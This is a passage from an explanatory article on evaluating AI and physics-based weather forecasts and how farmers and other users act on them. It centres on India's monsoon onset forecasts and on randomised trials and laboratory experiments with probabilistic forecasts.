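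This improved forecasts of temperature and wind high above the tropics by up to 25%. Near the ground, the gains reached 15% when the researchers checked the forecasts against ECMWF's analysis, but were typically only 1% to 3% at weather stations. The weather-station figure is more relevant to a road authority or farmer.

The choice of training score also matters. ECMWF trained the first operational AIFS ensemble on a version of the CRPS, and NVIDIA and Google DeepMind have adopted the same approach. Comparing such a model with the IFS by CRPS tests it on the score it was trained to optimise. Raeth and Ludwig suggest fine-tuning AI weather models on the costs of particular decisions instead. This would raise the same problems of reuse as training a price forecast for one battery.

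A user who has found the better model may have to repeat the comparison after an upgrade. ECMWF's AI model, the AIFS, starts each forecast from the physics-based IFS's analysis of the current weather, so a change to the IFS can make the AIFS less accurate. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that a new version of the analysis increased the old AIFS's errors in near-surface temperature by up to 20%. ECMWF retrained the AIFS on data from the new system and upgraded both models on 12 May 2026. Retraining removed the problem almost everywhere, but a small loss of accuracy remained in the Arctic, where the AIFS had been trained on little winter data from the new system.

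## Monsoon forecasts for farmers, and how people act on probabilities

Indian farmers who depend on the monsoon have to decide what to plant, how much land to use and when to sow before they know when the rains will arrive. The Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) explains that planting soon after the rains begin usually gives a longer growing season and a higher yield. But if a farmer sows after a few wet days and a dry spell follows, the seeds may not germinate, and the farmer would lose the money spent on them.

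### Onset forecasts by text message

In 2025, India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare sent text messages with monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, up to four weeks before the rains. The state of Odisha also sent recorded voice messages to about a million farmers. According to the University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change*, the university's researchers led the selection of the weather models, and Precision Development (PxD), a nonprofit that advises small farmers, led the design and testing of the messages.

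Earlier public forecasts mostly gave the date when the monsoon would reach Kerala, at the southern tip of India. That date is only weakly correlated with when the rains start in the rest of the country. The new forecasts were local and defined onset in a way that suits planting. Onset was the first day of a five-day wet spell with at least the usual rainfall for such a spell, provided that no ten-day dry spell followed within 30 days.

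*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) tested six AI models on this task, then combined two of them, Google's NeuralGCM and ECMWF's AIFS, with historical rainfall records. The records were needed because forecasting onset 30 days ahead by this definition requires a 60-day rainfall forecast, which is beyond the models' abilities. The combined model gives a predicted wet spell more weight at times of year when wet spells usually last.

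In the first season, the monsoon reached Kerala on 24 May, eight days early, and the press reported an early monsoon. Five days later it stopped advancing north for more than two weeks. The Innovation Commission reports that the forecasts predicted this pause three weeks ahead, and that farmers had no other forecast of it.

The forecasts were still coarse. Each covered a square more than 200 km from north to south and gave probabilities for whole weeks. The first message also came too late in seven of the 28 squares that received forecasts, where the rains had already started by the planting definition.

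PxD's *Scaling farmers' access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* describes a 2024 pilot in which 850,000 farmers in the state of Telangana received a nine-day range of likely onset dates. To choose the wording of the 2025 messages, PxD held focus groups with farmers and compared versions in A/B tests. The ministry sent weekly updates until continuous rains arrived.

India's weather service has since introduced a forecast for individual blocks, the subdivisions of a district. Outlook Business reports that the forecast gives probabilities every Wednesday for up to four weeks ahead, with a stated error margin of about four days.

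### What farmers already know

Climatology, the usual reference forecast, does not account for whether the rains have already started, which every farmer can see. In one area of southern India, the rains start in the week after 26 June in about 9% of years. But if they have not started by 26 June, the probability that they will start in the next week is 42%, because they start after 26 June in only about 21% of years, and 0.09/0.21 is roughly 0.42.

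*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) calls this updated climatology the *evolving-expectations model*. The paper uses it as a reference because some farmers take forecasts at face value. If a farmer's own expectation is close to 42% and a forecast replaces it with a worse estimate, the farmer may be worse off, even if the forecast beats ordinary climatology. On their own, the AI models did not beat the evolving-expectations model at lead times beyond about a week, so the researchers sent out the combined forecast.

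One week ahead, the combined forecast's Brier score for 2000 to 2024 was about 25% better than ordinary climatology's but only 15% better than the evolving-expectations model's. The advantage shrank with lead time but lasted up to four weeks ahead, compared with three weeks in an older test period, 1965 to 1978.

The 2025 results show how much a skill score depends on its reference. Over all four weeks, the combined forecast usually improved on ordinary climatology's Brier score by 5% to 10%, but in 2025 the improvement was about 20%. The forecast was about as accurate as in a typical year, but its skill score rose because the pause in the monsoon made climatology less accurate.

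### Why probabilities serve each farmer at least as well

Suppose the first rains have come, and a farmer can plant now or wait. Planting now gains \$10 if the rain continues. If a dry spell follows, a farmer with irrigation loses \$15 and one without it loses \$30. The first farmer should plant if the probability of a dry spell is below 40%, and the second if it is below 25%.

Over 30 such occasions, a calibrated forecast gives a 10% chance of a dry spell ten times, 30% ten times and 60% ten times. A forecaster could instead send a yes/no message, predicting a dry spell whenever the probability is above some cut-off. The table shows each farmer's average total gain if both make the best use of the forecasts they receive.

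| Message | Farmer with irrigation | Farmer without irrigation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, cut-off at 50% | \$100 | \$40 |
| Yes/no, cut-off at 20% | \$75 | \$60 |
| Probabilities | \$100 | \$60 |

Neither cut-off suits both farmers. The forecaster can't choose the right one for each farmer, because the ministry doesn't know who has irrigation, savings or a relative with a job in the city.

The design paper proves the general result in a few lines. As before, $a^*(F)$ is the best action under the forecast $F$. If $b$ is the action a farmer would take after a yes/no message made from $F$, then

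$$\mathbb{E}_F\left[c(a^*(F),Y)\right]\le\mathbb{E}_F\left[c(b,Y)\right]$$

because $a^*(F)$ is by definition the cheapest action under $F$, and $b$ is just one of the other possibilities. If the forecast is calibrated, these expected costs are also what the farmer pays on average on the occasions with that forecast. The inequality holds for every $F$, so it still holds after averaging over all forecasts. This is an application of Blackwell's theorem, since a yes/no message merges forecasts that the farmer might want to tell apart.

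The result guarantees only that probabilities leave no farmer worse off. The farmer with irrigation, for example, does equally well with probabilities and with a cut-off of 50%. The result also assumes that farmers understand the probabilities and act on them correctly. A range of likely dates, as in the 2024 pilot, is a simpler message but loses some of the benefit.

### Measuring changed decisions

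The design paper argues that comparing one season's incomes between farmers who received a forecast and farmers who did not can't show whether the forecast helps, however many farmers take part.

Suppose farmers receive a forecast of an 80% chance of a regional flood. Precautions cost \$10 and prevent a loss of \$100 if the flood comes, so they are worth \$70 on average. Researchers who ran a trial in that region for one season would measure a benefit of \$90 if the flood came and a loss of \$10 if it didn't. Adding more farmers would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be close to one of those two numbers. To get close to \$70, researchers would have to repeat the trial over many years and regions.

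Even average income over many years can be a misleading measure of a forecast's value if farmers are risk-averse. As with flood protection, a forecast can leave them better off while lowering their average income. In the paper's example, a farmer who buys drought insurance only when the forecast shows a high risk of drought earns 0.3% less on average but has a higher expected utility.

The paper therefore recommends measuring whether farmers change their decisions. If a forecast is calibrated and already includes what the farmer knew, a farmer who understands it will change plans only if the new plan has a better expected result. Each farmer who changes plans therefore benefits on average. Farmers who don't change plans this season may also benefit from forecasts, since this one might have given them no reason to change. Decisions are also easier to measure than harvests, which depend on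 pests, floods and much else.

Judging a forecast by how many farmers change their plans assumes that they understand it. A farmer who reads "30%" as "it won't happen" may also change plans, and the evaluator would count that as a success. The number of changed decisions also doesn't measure how much anyone gained, which a government needs to know when it compares forecasts with irrigation or loans. This method is a good way to test whether a forecast is relevant, but it is a poor substitute for measuring outcomes over several seasons.

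India's Press Information Bureau states that 31% to 52% of surveyed farmers adjusted their sowing and land preparation in response to the 2025 forecasts. Changes in farmers' decisions are the right thing to measure, but farmers' own accounts can't establish what they would have done without the messages. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a randomised comparison in Odisha, where farmers in 57 blocks received calls and texts and those in 61 blocks received only texts. Because both groups were sent the forecast, the comparison can measure the effect of adding calls but not the value of the forecast itself.

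### A randomised trial in 250 villages

The best evidence on monsoon forecasts comes from a trial that included a group without them. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, studied 250 villages in Telangana. The average farm there covers one hectare, and the monsoon brings 80% of the year's rain, according to NBER's *Weather Forecasts and Farming Practices in India*. The researchers randomly chose 100 villages to be offered a forecast, 50 to be offered insurance and 100 to be offered neither, according to slides by Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024).

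The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research issued the forecast about 40 days before the monsoon. Its model produces a probability distribution, which can be summarised for farmers as a likely range of dates. In tests on the past 50 years, the model was right about 73% of the time, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*.

Before the forecast arrived, the researchers asked farmers when they expected the monsoon. Some expected it up to four weeks earlier than others, and nearly half the variation was between farmers in the same village. These beliefs matter because a late monsoon usually means a poor season. In past years when the monsoon was three weeks late, cotton farmers lost between 6.9% and 11.5% of their yield, and rice farmers between 2.7% and 4.5%.

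The forecast that year was for an average onset date, which was bad news for farmers who had expected an early monsoon and good news for those who had expected a late one. Burlig and colleagues had specified in advance that they would analyse these groups separately. The table compares farmers in forecast villages with farmers in control villages who had similar expectations. Investment is an index, measured in standard deviations (SD).

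| Farmer had expected | Change in farm investment | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| An early monsoon | −0.08 SD (could be chance) | Less land under cultivation |
| An average monsoon | None | Nothing |
| A late monsoon | +0.31 SD | More land, more spending, more cash crops |

If the three groups were equally large, the average change would be less than 0.1 SD, and an evaluator who saw only that average might have concluded that the forecast had little effect. The difference between the early and late groups was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Farmers' expectations also ended up 26% closer to the actual onset date in forecast villages than in control villages.

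The effects on profit were less clear. Farmers who had expected a late monsoon invested and produced more but did not make more profit. Heavy floods in early July had damaged many of the villages. Among farmers unaffected by the floods, output and profit moved in the same direction as investment. This comparison is reasonable because the forecast didn't cause the floods, but it illustrates the design paper's warning about judging a forecast by one season's income.

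Burlig and colleagues also found that food consumption per person rose by 7% (p = 0.040) and an index of welfare rose by 0.06 SD (p = 0.048). They note that this is a little more than half the effect of a large irrigation scheme, at a much lower cost. Both results only just meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so the evidence that farmers changed their plans is much stronger than the evidence that they ended up better off. One reason to believe they did benefit is that they could also adjust their work outside the farm. Those who received bad news seemed to invest more in other businesses, although these estimates are imprecise.

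Most other trials also found that farmers respond to forecasts. The Innovation Commission counts six rigorous randomised trials of weather forecasts, five of which found changes in behaviour. The exception was in Maharashtra, where farmers received up to 100 messages a month covering prices and crop advice as well as weather, and may not have noticed the forecasts.

### How people act on stated probabilities

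Laboratory experiments can test whether people use probabilities well, because the researcher knows the best decision in every round. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error*, gave participants the road authority's problem. Salting a road cost \$1,000, and leaving it unsalted on a freezing night incurred a \$6,000 penalty, so the best decision was to salt whenever the probability of freezing was above about 17%.

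Some participants saw only a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. Others also saw the probability of freezing, advice on whether to salt, or both. Across three experiments, those who saw probabilities salted more often when they should have and less often when they shouldn't. They also trusted the forecast more, and larger forecast errors did less to discourage them from acting. Advice alone did not improve decisions, but advice combined with probabilities gave the best results.

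Möhrlen, Bessa and Fleischhut (2022), in *A decision-making experiment under wind power forecast uncertainty*, studied this question in the energy industry. Participants decided whether to sell 50% or 100% of an offshore wind farm's capacity for the next day, when very strong wind might force the turbines to shut down. They did this with single-valued forecasts and with probabilistic ones. Probabilities are useful here because, when wind speeds are high, a small forecast error can separate full output from none. The task is simpler than real trading, in which a seller can promise any amount.

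People can make poor decisions even when they know the exact distribution. In *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, Schweitzer and Cachon (2000) asked MBA students to order stock for which demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. Each unit sold for 12 francs, the experiment's currency. The best order was 225 when a unit cost 3 francs and 75 when it cost 9. The students ordered about 177 and 134 on average, in both cases too close to the mean demand of 150.

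The same habit can lose a little money or a lot. A student who always ordered 177 of the high-margin product would earn an average of 966 francs a round, 5% less than the maximum of 1,012. A student who always ordered 134 of the low-margin product would earn 43 francs, over 60% less than the maximum of 112. A better demand forecast could not have helped either student, because both already had the true distribution.

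PxD's *Customized Weather Forecasts for Improved Farmer Decision Making* (2024) describes a more recent experiment in which 1,212 coffee farmers in the Indian state of Karnataka played forecasting games. They saw probabilistic forecasts, made a decision, and then learned what the weather had been. Most of them understood the probabilities well. Most chose correctly when asked to pick the more likely of two forecasts, and a higher stated probability made them more likely to expect rain.

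But farmers who experienced a false alarm did worse in later rounds and were willing to pay less for a real forecast service. Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025), who report the experiment in *Weathering Climate Change*, also find that farmers revised their beliefs about a forecast's accuracy after false alarms. This is compatible with Joslyn and LeClerc's results, since stating a probability may reduce the loss of trust without preventing it entirely.

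A literature review by Ripberger and colleagues (2022), *Communicating probability information in weather forecasts*, covers many more studies. The design paper cites it as evidence that people can interpret probabilities, but that how well they do so depends on wording and context. Stating probabilities therefore seems to help, but a forecaster can't assume that a particular message will.

### Learning whether to trust a forecast

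The road authority knew how good its forecast was, but many users have to learn this by trial and error. *What is the true value of forecasts?* (Millner, 2009) models these users with reinforcement learning, a psychological theory in which people repeat choices that have worked well.

The effect on value is easy to see if a user follows the forecast on a share $f$ of occasions, whatever it predicts, and otherwise takes the best action without it. The average cost is then $fE_{\text{forecast}}+(1-f)E_{\text{clim}}$, so

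$$\text{REV}_{\text{realised}}=f\times\text{REV}$$

The road authority in the salting example had a forecast with an REV of 62.5%. If it followed that forecast on only 70% of nights and salted on all the others, its REV would fall to about 44% and its winter bill would rise from \$500,000 to \$650,000, even though the forecast's Brier score would not change.

In Millner's model, the loss of value is greatest for intermediate cost-loss ratios and intermediate forecast skill. This is probably because users lose nothing by ignoring a useless forecast and soon learn to trust a nearly perfect one. A forecast of intermediate skill is worth following but fails often enough to discourage people from using it. Users with very low or very high cost-loss ratios have less to lose because the same action is nearly always right for them.

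Monsoon forecasts are in this difficult middle range, and a farmer learns the outcome only once a year. If a forecast is right 73% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 61% chance of being wrong at least once in three years. Neighbours receive the same forecast, so a whole district may lose confidence in it at the same time.

Farmers can reasonably lose some trust in a forecast service after a failure. Suppose a farmer is 80% sure that a service's "70% chance of rain" is accurate and thinks that, if it is not, the true chance is 50%. After one dry day, the farmer should still be about 71% sure (0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, compared with 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10), so giving up on the service would be an overreaction. One good season is also weak evidence, but Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh, told the University of Chicago that the accurate 2025 forecast had increased his trust and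 that he would rely on such forecasts in future.

Over longer periods, farmers seem to learn which forecasts deserve attention. The Innovation Commission cites research by Rosenzweig and Udry that found that farmers invested more after a favourable forecast of total monsoon rain in the parts of India where those forecasts were more accurate. This was not a randomised trial, but it suggests that farmers can eventually come to use forecasts more when the forecasts are better.

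### Recovering part of the lost value

Forecasters can reply that the gap between ideal and realised value is partly a design problem that they can work on. Millner suggests that the learning model could help direct user education, presumably towards people whose cost-loss ratios make the gap largest. In the Karnataka experiment, however, a short video about probability improved farmers' decisions at first, but the benefit faded after they experienced false alarms. Repeating with each forecast how often such forecasts fail might work better than a single lesson, though this needs testing.

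Better presentation may also help with trust. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The cry wolf effect and weather-related decision making*, used the road-salting task again and found that slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly improve decisions, while adding a probability did. A weather service that can't improve its forecasts quickly can still change how it presents them.

A default action can help people who know the probabilities but don't act on them. If ordering software had filled in 75 units of the low-margin product, a student who accepted that number would have earned 112 francs a round instead of 43. The default works there because the company knows its own costs, but a ministry that sent every farmer the same planting instruction would bring back the problem of the single cut-off. Joslyn and LeClerc's best format, advice with a probability, avoids some of that problem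 because farmers can see when the advice doesn't fit their circumstances.

Some evidence suggests that farmers profit from advice based on weather forecasts. In a trial in Odisha, a digital advisory service raised profits by \$4.50 to \$13 per farmer on average, and by \$30 to \$47 in areas with too much rain, according to the Innovation Commission. The trial does not separate the effect of the advice from that of the forecasts.

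A forecast that achieves only part of its potential value can still be worth sending if it is cheap enough. India's 2025 programme cost about \$0.027 per farmer, including the forecasts, message testing and delivery. Michael Kremer, an economist who helps lead the Chicago initiative, estimated that it likely generated more than \$100 for farmers for each dollar spent, or an average of more than \$2.70 per farmer. Four earlier trials of weather forecasts and related services found gains of \$5 to \$141 per farmer. If each farmer who benefited gained \$5, just over half of the recipients would have to benefit to reach an average of \$2.70, but only one in 185 would have to benefit to cover the programme's cost.
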